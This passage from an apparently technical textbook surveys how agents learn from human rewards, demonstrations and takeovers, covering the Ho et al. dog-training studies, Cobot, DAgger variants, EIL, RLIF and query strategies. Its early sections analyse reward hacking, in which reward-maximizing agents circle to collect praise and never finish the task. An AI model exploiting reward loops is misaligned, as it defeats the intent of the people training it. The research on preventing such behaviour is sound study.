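On average, 69.8% of a player's rewards to Sophie were positive. If every reward had been at full strength (+1 or −1), the average reward would have been +0.40. Thomaz found that most players favoured positive rewards even in the first quarter of training, before Sophie was behaving correctly, so the bias wasn't just a response to good behaviour. Some players said they thought praise was better for learning.

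The more readily people praise, the more an agent can gain from loops like lifting the same cup over and over. Suppose the user gives +1 for each of the three steps of putting a cup away: lifting it, carrying it across the kitchen and placing it in drawer 6. With a discount factor of 0.9, finishing the task is worth

1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71

If the robot can find a way to earn +1 at every step without ever finishing, that is worth

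1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10

To make finishing the better choice, the user would have to give more than 10 for the last step, because the robot loses 10 by ending the episode. With a discount factor of 0.99, the user would have to give more than 100.

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, tested whether people's rewards contain such loops. They recruited volunteers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to train virtual dogs on a grid of nine tiles. The dog starts in the bottom left corner and should reach a house in the top right corner by going up the left side and along the top. The other four tiles are a garden it must avoid. Each volunteer saw 24 moves, each made by a different dog, and responded to each on a scale from a mild electric shock (−1) to a few treats (+1).

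The researchers then added up the rewards a single dog would receive for following the path for three steps and returning to the start through the garden. The total was positive for 36 of the 39 people and averaged +1.20. A dog that maximized its reward would repeat this loop forever and never enter the house.

The circle arose because the punishments for going through the garden didn't cancel the praise for the correct steps. It doesn't depend on a general bias towards praise, since rewards and punishments in this experiment balanced almost exactly, averaging −0.03 over all the moves.

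In 2019, Ho, Cushman and colleagues reanalysed these data and added several experiments in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*. They found two common ways of giving rewards. Fifteen of the 39 people rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 rewarded any step that stayed on the path, even one leading away from the house, so a dog could collect praise by walking back and forth. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 80 new people, such loops appeared for 36 of the 40 whose scale offered physical consequences, such as a biscuit or a shock, and for 35 of the 40 whose scale offered only praise and scolding.

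### Message or payment?

Ho and colleagues conclude that people use reward and punishment to communicate which actions are right, not as payments for the learner to maximize. But the trainers may have created loops by accident, like a designer who gives a robot a bonus for every newly opened drawer, intending it to maximize the total, and fails to foresee what it will do. The trainers did seem to believe that dogs care about the total, since 35 of the 39 said that a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to no response at all. However, noticing that 24 separate answers add up to a loop is much harder than judging one sequence.

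A better test is to let the trainer see the loop happen. In three further experiments by Ho and colleagues, with 180 people each, every person trained one learner for ten "game days", with a bonus that was supposed to depend on how well the learner did afterwards. Four of the six learning algorithms maximized reward. The other two used Bayes' rule to infer which behaviour the trainer wanted, much as policy shaping does. With simulated trainers, all six could learn the task if the trainer rewarded mainly the last step and punished moves in the wrong direction.

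People easily taught the two learners that treated rewards as signals, but often failed with the four that maximized reward. In the first of these experiments, the reward-maximizing dogs learned to stay on the path, then kept collecting praise there instead of going into the house. Their trainers did not lower the rewards for the intermediate steps in response. If anything, they gave slightly more to the dogs that planned ahead, which were also harder to teach. The results were similar when the researchers stopped the dogs from exploring at random and when they replaced the dogs with preschool children.

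These experiments make the accident explanation less likely, although ten short days may not be enough for someone to work out why a dog keeps turning round. Evidence about how punishment is received also supports the communication explanation. In *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) report that people expect a harmless punishment with a clear message to be as effective as a harmful one. For someone designing a learning algorithm, the distinction hardly matters, because an agent that maximizes total reward will exploit the loops whether they come from communication or lack of foresight.

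### Ways to stop the circling

The trainer can remove a loop by giving less reward for intermediate steps or more punishment for going back. But if the trainer rewards the robot only when the cup reaches drawer 6, the robot gets no help until it succeeds by chance, which is the problem human reward was supposed to solve. Punishing the robot for going back lets the trainer keep praising intermediate steps, but the volunteers who watched their dogs exploit the loops rarely managed to remove them in ten days.

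The designer can instead lower the discount factor. At 0.5, an endless series of +1 rewards is worth 2, so any final reward above 2 makes the robot finish. However, a reward ten steps ahead then counts for only about a thousandth of its full value, so the robot depends on the supervisor for guidance in between. TAMER, which in effect uses a discount factor of 0, depends on that guidance at every step.

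A designer may still want the agent to plan ahead, so that the supervisor can reward reaching a goal and let the agent work out how to get there. MacGlashan and colleagues note that later work combined TAMER's learned rewards with a planning algorithm, but this requires a model of how actions change the environment and special treatment of the end of an episode.

The end of an episode matters because it cuts off all further reward. One possible treatment is to calculate future reward as if the next episode followed immediately, so that the learner loses nothing by finishing. Another experiment by Ho and colleagues, in which 37 people trained a single dog for eight days, gives a rough idea of whether this would work. On the last day, the dog followed the six-step circle and earned an average of 0.67 for it, or 0.11 per step, compared with about 0.65 for each correct step on the path. A dog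 that started again after entering the house would therefore earn more by going home repeatedly than by circling through the garden. But the treatment wouldn't work with people who reward every step on the path, because the dog would earn just as much by walking back and forth as by going home.

The agent can also treat rewards as signals instead of adding them up, like the learners that people taught successfully. Loops then do no harm, but the agent needs an assumption about which behaviours the person might be trying to teach. The nine-tile grid has 2,592 possible policies, one for each combination of moves from the eight tiles outside the house. If the agent considers all of them equally likely, praise on one tile gives it no information about the right move on another. Ho and colleagues also tried a learner that considered only the 398 policies that would be optimal for some assignment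 of good, bad and neutral tiles. That should let the learner generalize from one tile to others, but people were less successful at teaching it.

### Compared with what?

If a reward tells the agent only whether an action is right or wrong, it should not depend on what the agent did earlier. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this with another virtual dog on Mechanical Turk. The dog had to reach a yellow tile as fast as possible without crossing green ones. The researchers told each trainer that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and for two episodes it behaved accordingly. A bad dog walked straight across the green tiles, an alright dog took a detour around them, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. In the third episode every dog took the detour. The table shows how people scored the first step of the detour, on a scale from −50 to 50, and what the detour's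 advantage would be for each dog.

| Earlier behaviour | Mean score | Median score | Advantage of the detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 | Positive |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | Zero |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | Negative |

People who had seen the dog do worse earlier praised the same step that the others criticised. This is a problem for TAMER and policy shaping, which both assume that the learner's earlier behaviour doesn't affect the feedback people give.

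The results fit COACH better, but they don't show that people report the advantage. If people did, the alright dog would have scored about zero for doing what it always did, and the good dog would have scored lowest. Instead, the alright dog had the lowest average, although it was not significantly different from the good dog's. Perhaps trainers were punishing the alright dog for failing to improve. Answers also varied widely, with a standard deviation of more than 20 points in every group.

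In another experiment by Ho and colleagues, 41 people trained a dog that performed perfectly for seven days in a row. The reward for a correct intermediate step fell from about 0.9 early in training to about 0.4 on the twelfth day. Rewards should have stayed the same throughout if they only indicated that an action was right, and should have fallen to zero once the dog had mastered the task if they measured the advantage, so neither account fits by itself. People seem to mark actions as right but also take into account what the learner can already do.

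Trainers can judge the learner's ability. In the experiment with 37 people, trainers rated their dog after each day, and these ratings had an average correlation of 0.95 with the probability that the dog chose its actions correctly. Their ratings of its improvement from day to day were less accurate, with a correlation of 0.44. COACH relies on this kind of judgement, which would be harder to make about a robot arm that chooses among many continuous movements.

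These results agree, which should make them easier to trust, but they are not fully independent. Ho is an author of both the COACH paper and the other dog experiments. Both groups used virtual dogs on small grids and recruited people on the same website. Sophie's Kitchen is the only one of these studies with a different kind of learner, and it had the fewest participants. Within these limits, the studies strongly support the finding that an agent shouldn't simply maximize human reward. They provide much less evidence for any particular formula to use instead, and different people may need different ones.

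### Why people stop giving rewards

The trainers in the dog experiments had to respond after every move. Outside an experiment, people can stop giving feedback whenever they like, as the developers of the chat-room agent Cobot found. Cobot was active in LambdaMOO, an online community where people chatted and acted out scenes in text. Every few minutes it chose one of nine actions, such as proposing a topic, introducing two people to each other or staying silent. Anyone present could reward or punish it with a command. Cobot also counted hugs as rewards and spanks as punishments, but gave them less weight.

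*A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2000) reports on five months in which Cobot took 63,123 actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 people, about one response for every 20 actions. Most people soon lost interest, with 218 of the 254 responding 20 times or fewer and only 15 responding 50 times or more. One person, whom the paper calls User M, gave 594 responses, almost a fifth of the total.

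Cobot learned a separate policy for each person and combined the policies of whoever was in the room. For most people it had too little feedback to learn clear preferences, so their policies stayed close to random. User M liked "roll calls", a word game in which everyone who agrees with a statement joins in, and Cobot's policy for M learned to choose them 99% of the time. Another regular, User S, preferred comments on the mood of the room, and Cobot's policy for S chose them 38% of the time, compared with 11% for a random choice.

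Even so, Cobot's average reward fell over the five months. Isbell and colleagues give two reasons. Tastes changed, as a joke that was fun at first became irritating, and people who were satisfied with Cobot's behaviour no longer felt the need to reward it. Users M and S both gave less feedback over time, even though Cobot had learned what they liked.

Sophie's players gave an average of 0.77 rewards per action, and the rate rose over the first three quarters of training. Thomaz had expected it to fall, as it had with Cobot. She attributes the rise to players noticing that their rewards were working. The two results are compatible, because Sophie's players had agreed to teach her a task and were watching her improve during a single session, whereas Cobot's users in LambdaMOO had come to chat, and most of them gave too little feedback to see any effect.

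MacGlashan and colleagues point out that people could give less feedback because they are tired, as well as because the learner has improved. The experiment with seven perfect days makes fatigue less convincing as the whole explanation, because people had to respond to every step and still chose smaller rewards. By the twelfth day, the reward for the circle through the garden could no longer be distinguished from zero. That would be too late for a reward-maximizing dog, which would have encountered the loop when people were still giving larger rewards.

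A fall in human reward is therefore a poor measure of whether an agent is getting worse. Isbell and colleagues instead looked at how Cobot behaved when a particular person was in the room. When User M or User S arrived, Cobot shifted towards the actions that person had rewarded, and it went back to choosing more evenly after they left.

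## How does an agent learn from demonstrations given as it acts?

A user who guides the robot's arm to drawer 6 shows it which drawer to open, whereas a "bad" for opening drawer 3 rules out only one of the eight drawers. Behaviour cloning can turn such demonstrations into a policy, but the hard part is getting them for the states where the agent will need them.

### Why a copied policy drifts

Distribution shift can get worse during an episode, because one error makes the next more likely. Suppose the robot carries a cup to drawer 6 in 100 small movements, and its cloned policy copies the user correctly 99% of the time in the states that the recordings cover. Its first error moves the gripper a few centimetres off the straight line that the user always followed. The recordings don't cover that position, so the next movement is more likely to be wrong, and each further error takes the gripper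 farther from the recorded states.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give bounds on how much this can cost. Let T be the number of steps in an episode, π* the supervisor's policy and π the learner's. J(π) is the expected total cost of an episode under π, where each step costs between 0 and 1. Let ε be the probability that the learner chooses a different action from the supervisor, measured in the states that the supervisor visits. For behaviour cloning, the bound is

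J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

With T = 100 and ε = 0.01, the last term is 100, which is the most any policy can lose in 100 steps, so the bound guarantees nothing. One factor of T comes from the number of steps at which the first error can happen, and the other from the number of steps that error can affect. The robot makes at least one error in 63% of episodes. It loses an average of 37 of the 100 steps if it never recovers from its first error, and an average of one if it always recovers immediately.

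The bound is better for a policy that is accurate in the states it reaches itself. Let ε now be the error rate in those states, and let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the supervisor chooses every action after it. Then

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

To see why, we can imagine an episode in which the learner controls the first few steps and the supervisor controls the rest. Giving the learner one more step changes a single action, which is wrong with probability ε and, if wrong, adds at most u to the total loss. Going from full supervisor control to full learner control takes T such changes, which together add at most uTε on average.

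With the same numbers, uTε equals u. If the user could bring the gripper back to the line in a couple of movements, u is about 2, and so is the extra cost. But if the robot can drop the cup at the start, and every later step counts as a failure, u is 100 and the bound is no better than before. Using 0.01 in both formulas also makes the second bound look better than it should, because the learner's states are more varied than the supervisor's, which makes a 1% error rate harder to achieve. Still, with an error rate of 5% and u = 2, the extra cost is at most 10.

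### DAgger: label the learner's own states

To be accurate in the states it reaches itself, the learner needs to know what the supervisor would do there. DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", collects this information in rounds:

1. The supervisor performs the task, and the program fits a first policy to the recordings.
2. The learner acts, and the program records the states it reaches.
3. The supervisor labels each of those states with the action they would have taken.
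4. The program adds the new labels to all the earlier ones.
5. It fits a new policy to the whole collection and goes back to step 2.

At the end, the program keeps whichever policy performed best in tests.

Each new policy reaches different states from the one before, so a single round can't guarantee that the next policy will do well, and the proof covers all the rounds together. Because each policy is the best fit to all the labels so far, the average error of the successive policies, each in its own states, approaches the error of the best single policy on the pooled data. At least one of them must be as good as that average, and its bound is uTε plus a constant, where ε is the best single policy's error. The number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to uT. The proof also requires a strongly convex loss function, and the loss isn't strongly convex for neural networks.

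Ross and colleagues tried DAgger on a racing game where the kart can fall off a track floating in space. A person provided the correct steering, and each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labels. Behaviour cloning didn't improve with more laps, because the person's laps were all alike and never showed how to get back from the edge. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the kart no longer fell off.

In *Super Mario Bros.*, the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching one, so the recordings never showed what to do right next to it. DAgger's learner also got stuck, but it received labels for those positions and learned to jump out of them. It covered about 3,000 units of a stage 4,200 to 4,300 units long. However, the expert was a scripted teacher, a planning program that had access to the game's internal state, could calculate the effects of future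 actions, and could label thousands of positions without fatigue.

### Steering a car that doesn't respond

Step 3 is harder for people. In the basic version of DAgger, the user indicates with a joystick where the arm should go while the arm goes somewhere else. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) points out that people control a machine well only if they can feel how it responds. A driver turns the wheel, sees how far the car has moved and adjusts. If the car doesn't respond to the wheel, the driver's steering no longer shows how they would really drive.

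DAgger also has a version that executes the supervisor's action with some probability at each step and the learner's action otherwise. This gives the person some control, but the random switching feels like a delay in the steering. Kelly and colleagues compare this to pilots who overcorrect when an automatic system interferes with their controls. The learner then copies the person's overcorrections.

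Supervisors could avoid the joystick by labelling recorded states afterwards, but this is tiring and much of the work is wasted. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, note that DAgger requires labels in states that neither an expert nor a good learner would visit. If an early policy wedges the gripper behind the dishwasher door for 50 steps, the supervisor has to label all 50. Other versions of DAgger reduce the number of labels by letting the learner choose when to request them, but the supervisor then has to respond whenever it does.

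### Taking over and handing back

HG-DAgger ("human-gated" DAgger) lets the supervisor decide when to take over. The learner acts until the supervisor thinks it has entered an unsafe state. The supervisor then takes full control, returns it to a safe state and hands control back. The program records only the supervisor's actions during these recoveries, adds them to the earlier data and fits a new policy after each round.

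Kelly and colleagues tested this on a car that had to weave between parked cars on a two-lane road. All the methods started from the same policy, cloned from 10,000 labelled actions, and received about 2,000 more labelled actions in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger, whose performance became unstable in later rounds. By then DAgger was giving the person control less often, and the researchers suspect that this made the steering seem delayed, which made the person's labels worse.

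Kelly and colleagues also tested the policies on a real car with simulated obstacles. The cloned policy left the road six times and had one collision, DAgger's policy left the road once and had one collision, and HG-DAgger's policy did neither. The reported rates imply that the cloned policy and DAgger's each drove only about a kilometre, and Kelly and colleagues warn against reading much into the difference.

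Takeovers can also help identify risky states. The learner in HG-DAgger is a group of neural networks whose outputs tend to differ in unfamiliar states. The program records how much they differ at every takeover and averages the last quarter of these values to get a threshold. In simulation, the trained policy had 12 times as many collisions per metre when it started in states above the threshold as when it started in states below it. A robot could therefore use the threshold to decide when to hand over control.

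Kelly and colleagues say the method is unsuitable for tasks in which a person can't recognise danger and respond in time.

### Learning from the moments when nobody steps in

HG-DAgger discards everything the learner did on its own. If a user grabs the robot's arm whenever it swings a cup towards the tap, HG-DAgger records how the user pulled the arm back, but not the swing that made this necessary or the long stretches when the user was content to watch. The robot can therefore learn to recover perfectly from these swings but keep making them, so the user still has to intervene constantly.

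Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, in *Learning from Interventions*, use the discarded steps as well. Their method, Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), assumes that the supervisor steps in as soon as the robot's behaviour is no longer good enough. It learns a score Q(s, a) for each action, where a lower score is better, and the robot takes the action with the lowest score. Unlike the Q-value in reinforcement learning, this score doesn't predict a return. It only has to satisfy three kinds of constraint, in which B is a fixed threshold:

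- Q(s, a) ≤ B for the robot's actions well before a takeover, because the supervisor let them pass;
- Q(s, a) > B for the robot's last few actions before a takeover;
- Q(s, a) < Q(s, a′) for each action a that the supervisor takes during a recovery and every other action a′ available in that state.

Each violated constraint adds a penalty equal to the size of the violation. Suppose B is 0. A movement that the user allowed scores 0.3, which adds 0.3. The swing just before the takeover scores −0.5 when it should be above 0, which adds 0.5. The user then lifts the arm. Lifting scores 0.2 and moving left scores 0.1, so the difference adds 0.1. The total penalty is 0.9, and training adjusts the scores to reduce it. As in DAgger, the program pools the data from all rounds.

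The constraints on good-enough actions don't require the robot to do what the user would have done. If two routes to drawer 6 are both acceptable, the user can let the robot take either without teaching it to prefer one.

The main test used a one-tenth-scale model car that chose among 64 short paths, scoring each on features such as its curvature and distance from obstacles. A person supervised the car around a sharp right turn for 24 rounds of 70 steps. The first two columns of the table show how many steps each method needed before the car reliably avoided collisions, and the last shows how jerky the steering was at the end of training.

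| | Steps driven by the person | All steps | Jerkiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | more than 1,680 | more than 1,680 | 0.0090 |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 |
| EIL | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 |
| The person driving | – | – | 0.0114 |

EIL's 311 steps correspond to about one minute of human control, and at the same rate, the person would have watched the car for nearly four minutes in all. HG-DAgger needed less human driving and half as many steps overall, so on the real car, the benefit of also learning from the times when the supervisor didn't intervene was smoother driving. The researchers explain that HG-DAgger's policy is less smooth because it learns mostly from recoveries, which are jerky.

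In simulation, EIL also needed the fewest labels, but the supervisor there was a program that scored paths on the same features as the learner, which made it unusually well suited to the method.

EIL also needs a consistent supervisor. Spencer and colleagues told the person supervising the model car to intervene as consistently as possible. In an experiment with a racing game, they used a program as the supervisor, and it often gave very different scores to states that looked alike. EIL and HG-DAgger learned faster than DAgger at first, but both then stopped improving.

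The supervisor's silence could also mean that they looked away. For this reason, TAMER skips the update when the supervisor gives no reward, whereas EIL counts silence as approval. *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) models how people decide to intervene, so that the agent can learn both when they take over and when they don't. It reports that a few interventions can be enough to learn a policy.

### The takeover as a negative reward

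All these methods copy the supervisor's recoveries, so the learner is limited if those recoveries are poor. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copies the driver will learn to brake hard at the last moment instead of learning to avoid such situations. The driver was right to step in, even though braking hard is a bad example for normal driving.

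RLIF, short for "reinforcement learning via intervention feedback", turns that decision into a reward. The robot's last action before a takeover gets −1 and every other action gets 0. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains a policy to avoid takeovers. Suppose one route to drawer 6 passes close to the tap, and the user grabs the arm just after the fifth step. With a discount factor of 0.9, that route has a return of −0.9⁴ ≈ −0.66. A wider route that the user never interrupts has a return of 0, so the robot learns to prefer it from the first step.

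When the supervisor takes over, that single act now supplies both a human reward and a demonstration. The timing of the takeover is the reward, and the recovery shows what happens when someone lifts the arm away from the tap. The algorithm stores the supervisor's actions with the robot's own experience and learns from their consequences, but it is not required to imitate them.

In most of the experiments, the supervisor was a program with two separate parts. One part chose the supervisor's actions, and Luo and colleagues could make it as unskilled as they liked. The other part rated actions. If it rated the supervisor's action clearly above the robot's, the program took over with a probability of about 95%. The table shows results for a simulated hand turning a pen and for two simulated walking machines, where 100 is the score of a reference expert.

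| Task | Supervisor's own score | RLIF | RLIF, random takeovers | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen | about 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 |
| Turning a pen | about 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Walking on two legs | about 110 | 109 | 107 | 54 |
| Walking on two legs | about 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| Hopping on one leg | about 110 | 109 | 94 | 80 |
| Hopping on one leg | about 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

RLIF's advantage is largest when the supervisor acts badly but judges well. In the walking task, a supervisor who scored only about 20 trained a learner that scored 103, but the learner scored 19 when the same supervisor took over at random times. Timing matters less for hopping, where random takeovers still produced a score of 75, so some of RLIF's success has another source. Copying can be just as good when the supervisor walks very well. A version of HG-DAgger with random takeovers scored 113 with the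 best walking supervisor, slightly ahead of RLIF.

The theory also treats the supervisor's judgement separately from their actions. With DAgger, the learned policy falls short of the best possible return, V*, by at most V* − V_exp plus an error term, where V_exp is the return of the supervisor's own actions. For RLIF, the bound is the smaller of V* − V_exp and V* − V_ref, plus the same error term, where V_ref is the return of a policy that acts as well as the supervisor judges. If V* is 1, V_exp is 0.5 and V_ref is 0.9, the bounds before adding the error term are 0.5 for DAgger and 0.1 for RLIF. In theory, RLIF has no advantage if the supervisor judges no better than they act. In the experiments, making the supervisor's judgement less accurate made the learned policy worse.

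*Q-OIL* (2026) offers evidence on how well these assumptions describe real people. In its study, eight people who already knew how to operate robots remotely supervised a simulated robot as it trained on three tasks. The person's action was better than the robot's in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. In the rest, the robot's action was at least as good, so copying every correction would often have made the robot no better, or made it worse. This supports RLIF's decision not to rely on the recovery.

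The same people tended to step in when the robot stopped making progress. The timing of their interventions is therefore informative, but less precise than in RLIF's simulations, where the program compared one action with another. If the robot has been stuck for 20 steps, the −1 falls on the last of them, and the learning algorithm has to identify which earlier step caused the robot to get stuck.

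RLIF has also worked with a human operator. Using camera images, a robot arm learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 mm. It succeeded in every test after six rounds, which took 20 minutes including robot resets and computation. It also learned to unfold a cloth with 95% success after seven rounds. Both results depend on an operator who keeps watching, because a robot that nobody interrupts gets the highest possible return, 0, even if it does the task badly.

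### Forty people try both signals

The takeover experiments compare algorithms and don't show whether people find it easier to teach with rewards or by controlling the agent's actions. In *Supervised Autonomy for Online Learning in Human-Robot Interaction*, Senft, Baxter and colleagues (2017) asked 40 people to try both methods in a rebuilt version of Sophie's Kitchen, the cake-baking game from Thomaz and Breazeal's experiments. Each person trained the robot from scratch three times with each method, for up to 25 minutes at a time. Half the participants started with each method.

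In the reward condition, people rated the robot's last action with a slider and could click on an object to direct the robot's attention. After a negative reward, the robot tried to undo the action. In the control condition, the robot looked at the object or place it was going to use next and waited two seconds. The person could click to choose a different action or do nothing and let the robot go ahead. The program converted both responses into fixed rewards, +0.5 for an action the person chose and +0.25 for one they let pass.

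Participants taught the robot much more successfully with control than with rewards. Only 12.5% of them taught the whole recipe with rewards, whereas 79 of the 120 training sessions with control were successful. People who started with rewards spent a median of 16.3 minutes on their first session, compared with 9.0 minutes for those who started with control. They also found it more demanding, with an average workload rating of 12.9 compared with 9.0. By the last control session, more than half the people taught the recipe without the robot making a fatal mistake, such as putting the spoon in the oven. Of the 40 participants, 38 preferred control, although ten thought that teaching with rewards was more natural.

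One of the researchers also trained the robot five times with each method, using the best strategy for each. Training took an average of 4.5 minutes with rewards and 36 seconds with control. The robot made no fatal mistakes with control but still made about three per session with rewards, because even an expert could only react after the robot had acted.

These differences are large, but they don't isolate the effect of demonstrations versus rewards, because the reward condition also included clicks for guidance and the learning algorithm in the control condition received only rewards. The conditions differed most in how complete those rewards were. Senft and colleagues used a variant of Q-learning that doesn't pass rewards back to earlier steps, so the robot needed a reward for every correct action. It got one automatically in the control condition, but in the reward condition people had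 to remember to give it, and the researchers attribute most of the failures to people who didn't reward correct actions consistently. An algorithm that passes rewards back might have learned better despite the missing rewards.

The participants' experience also mattered. In Thomaz and Breazeal's own study of guidance and rewards, only one of 13 people failed to teach the recipe, but the participants knew more about machine learning.

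The task also favoured control, because everyone had written instructions for baking the cake and could choose each correct action with a click. Someone who can tell when a robot hand has turned a pen well but can't operate its 24 joints would have to judge the attempts instead. In the cake task, if the person was distracted for two seconds, the robot carried out a wrong action, received the automatic +0.25 and learned to repeat the action. Sometimes it ended up moving left and right in a loop until the person stepped in.

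## When should an agent ask for a reward or a demonstration?

If the robot asks for help when it needs it, the user can leave the kitchen. But if it asks about every cup, it saves the user no work, and if it never asks, it may fill the wrong drawer all week. The designer therefore has to define a measure of how much the agent needs help, one the agent can compute while nobody is watching, and decide how high it must be before the agent interrupts someone.

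### Unfamiliar and ambiguous states

Chernova and Veloso (2014), in *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy*, a paper that first appeared in 2009, designed a method for agents that learn only from demonstrations. The policy is a classifier that takes in a state and returns an action together with its confidence in that action. Before each action, the agent makes two checks:

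- It measures the distance from the current state to the most similar state in the demonstrations, and asks for help if the distance is too large.
- It looks at the classifier's confidence, and asks for help if the confidence is too low.

The distance limit is three times the average distance between a demonstrated state and its nearest neighbour. If each recorded gripper position is on average 2 cm from its nearest neighbour, the limit is 6 cm, so a robot whose gripper is 9 cm from the nearest recorded position stops and asks. The confidence check is for familiar states in which the right action is unclear, such as when the user puts cups in drawer 6 and glasses in drawer 7 but the robot can barely tell them apart in its camera images.

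An agent that decides when to ask based only on its confidence would miss some unfamiliar states. If the demonstrated states form a ring, many classifiers are most confident in the middle, where they have no data.

Earlier systems used one confidence threshold that the designer picked by hand. If the threshold is too high, the agent asks for demonstrations in states where the existing ones all agree, and if it is too low, the agent acts alone where they conflict. Chernova and Veloso's program computes its thresholds from the demonstrations and updates them after each new one. The confidence threshold starts at infinity, so at first the agent asks for a demonstration in every state.

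While it waits for an answer, the agent stands still but keeps observing. If the state changes, it attaches the supervisor's answer to the latest state, since the supervisor is probably looking at that one. If the new state is familiar, it carries on without an answer. This only works where the agent can safely pause, and a car in traffic often can't.

In a simulated driving task, an agent that chose when to ask for demonstrations needed fewer of them than when a human teacher chose. But an agent doesn't ask when it is confidently wrong, so Chernova and Veloso also let the teacher correct mistakes with extra demonstrations. They found these corrections critical for good performance, so the teacher still had to watch the agent.

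### Predicting a disagreement with the supervisor

An agent can also use past answers to learn to predict when it is likely to be wrong. *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2016) introduced SafeDAgger, a version of DAgger that also learns a safety policy. SafeDAgger compares the learner's actions with the supervisor's in states the supervisor has already labelled. It then trains the safety policy to predict, from the state, whether the two actions would differ by more than a fixed amount.

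During data collection, a safety policy predicts how much the learner's action differs from the supervisor's. The learner drives when the predicted difference is small, and the supervisor drives when it is large. The agent can make this prediction at every step because it doesn't need to ask the supervisor anything. Most of the new labels come from states that the learner would have handled badly, and these states get harder as the learner improves.

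In simulated driving, SafeDAgger made fewer queries than DAgger and trained its policy more efficiently. However, the supervisor was a program, and the learned policy can only be as good as the supervisor it copies. The safety policy is also learned from limited data, so its prediction may be as unreliable as the learner's action in a state unlike any the supervisor has labelled.

A large difference from the supervisor matters more in some situations than in others. If the gripper is 3 cm off course in the middle of the kitchen, the robot has plenty of room to correct it, but the same error at the edge of a drawer can break the cup. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) therefore has the robot ask a person to take over when either novelty or risk is too high. *Novelty* is how much several copies of the policy, trained on different samples of the data, disagree about the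 action. *Risk* is the estimated probability that the robot will fail to complete the task from its current state.

The supervisor sets a budget, such as helping in 10% of steps, and the program chooses thresholds that about 10% of recent states exceed. This makes the supervisor's workload predictable, but the budget doesn't depend on how much help the robot needs, so even a robot that hardly ever fails will get help in about 10% of steps. The developers also tested the method with ten people, who each supervised three simulated robots while doing another task that required concentration. Both the people and the robots did better than with the next best method.

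### When estimates of value disagree

An agent that also receives an environment reward can learn a lot on its own, so it should ask for help only in states where its experience doesn't make clear which action is best. In *Active Deep Q-learning with Demonstration*, Chen, Tangkaratt and colleagues (2018) tried two ways of finding such states, using neural networks that estimate Q-values.

In one version, the network has ten outputs, or heads, each of which gives its own estimate of every Q-value. The program turns each head's Q-values into probabilities of choosing each action, which gives ten policies π₁ to π₁₀. The uncertainty is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them:

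uncertainty = H(average of the policies) − average of H(π₁), …, H(π₁₀)

Here H is the entropy, which is highest when all actions are equally likely. The difference is zero if all the heads agree and grows as they disagree more.

Suppose two heads each estimate Q-values for two drawers. One head gives the drawers 1 and 0, and the other gives them 0 and 1. The uncertainty is 0.11. If one head instead gives 0.5 and 0.4, and the other 0.4 and 0.5, they still rank different drawers highest, but the uncertainty is only 0.001. In the second case, the choice of drawer hardly matters, so the robot has little reason to ask. Counting only which drawer each head ranks highest would treat the two cases as equally uncertain.

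The other version adds random noise to the last layer of the network and learns how large the noise should be. The uncertainty is the resulting variance in the Q-value of the action the agent would choose.

In both versions, the agent asks for a demonstration when its uncertainty is high compared with recent steps. Neither uses a fixed threshold, because the typical level of uncertainty changes during training and differs between tasks. After the agent asks, the teacher controls the next five steps, and the agent learns from those as well as from its own experience.

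For each task, Chen and colleagues gave every method of deciding when to ask the same number of demonstrated steps, such as 100 for swinging up a two-part arm. The table shows the median number of training steps, in thousands, that each agent needed to solve three of the tasks. Training on the last two tasks stopped at 500,000 steps.

| Task | Network | No help | Asks at every step until the budget runs out | Asks at random | Asks when uncertain |
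|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up an arm | Ten heads | 57 | 45 | 31 | 25 |
| | Noisy | 114 | 73 | 55 | 8 |
| Driving up a hill | Ten heads | 210 | 170 | 100 | 85 |
| | Noisy | 190 | 295 | 170 | 230 |
| Landing a spacecraft | Ten heads | 260 | 310 | 218 | 205 |
| | Noisy | 355 | 500 | 160 | 48 |

Asking when uncertain was fastest in five of the six rows. But with the ten-headed network, asking at random gave between 77% and 88% of the improvement over no help. Spreading the questions out, instead of asking them all at the beginning, mattered most for that network. The noisy network had much larger gains on two tasks, but on the hill task, asking when uncertain did worse than asking at random or not at all.

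Chen and colleagues used partly trained networks as teachers because these were good but imperfect. The learners often outscored their teachers. When the researchers instead used a perfect teacher and replaced 40% of its actions with random ones, the agent learned more slowly and reached a lower score. The agent seems to cope better with a teacher that is consistently slightly wrong than with an erratic one.

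### Asking when progress stalls

An agent can also ask for help when it stops improving, not only when it is uncertain about one state. *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muraleedharan and Anamika, 2025) presents SPARQ, in which the agent asks which action to take if its performance drops by more than a set amount or hasn't improved for a set number of steps. It must then wait before asking again, and it stops asking when it has used up its budget.

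SPARQ was tested on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a cube, with a program as the teacher. Without help, the arm succeeded 61% of the time.

| When the agent asks | Success rate | Share of the budget used |
|---|---|---|
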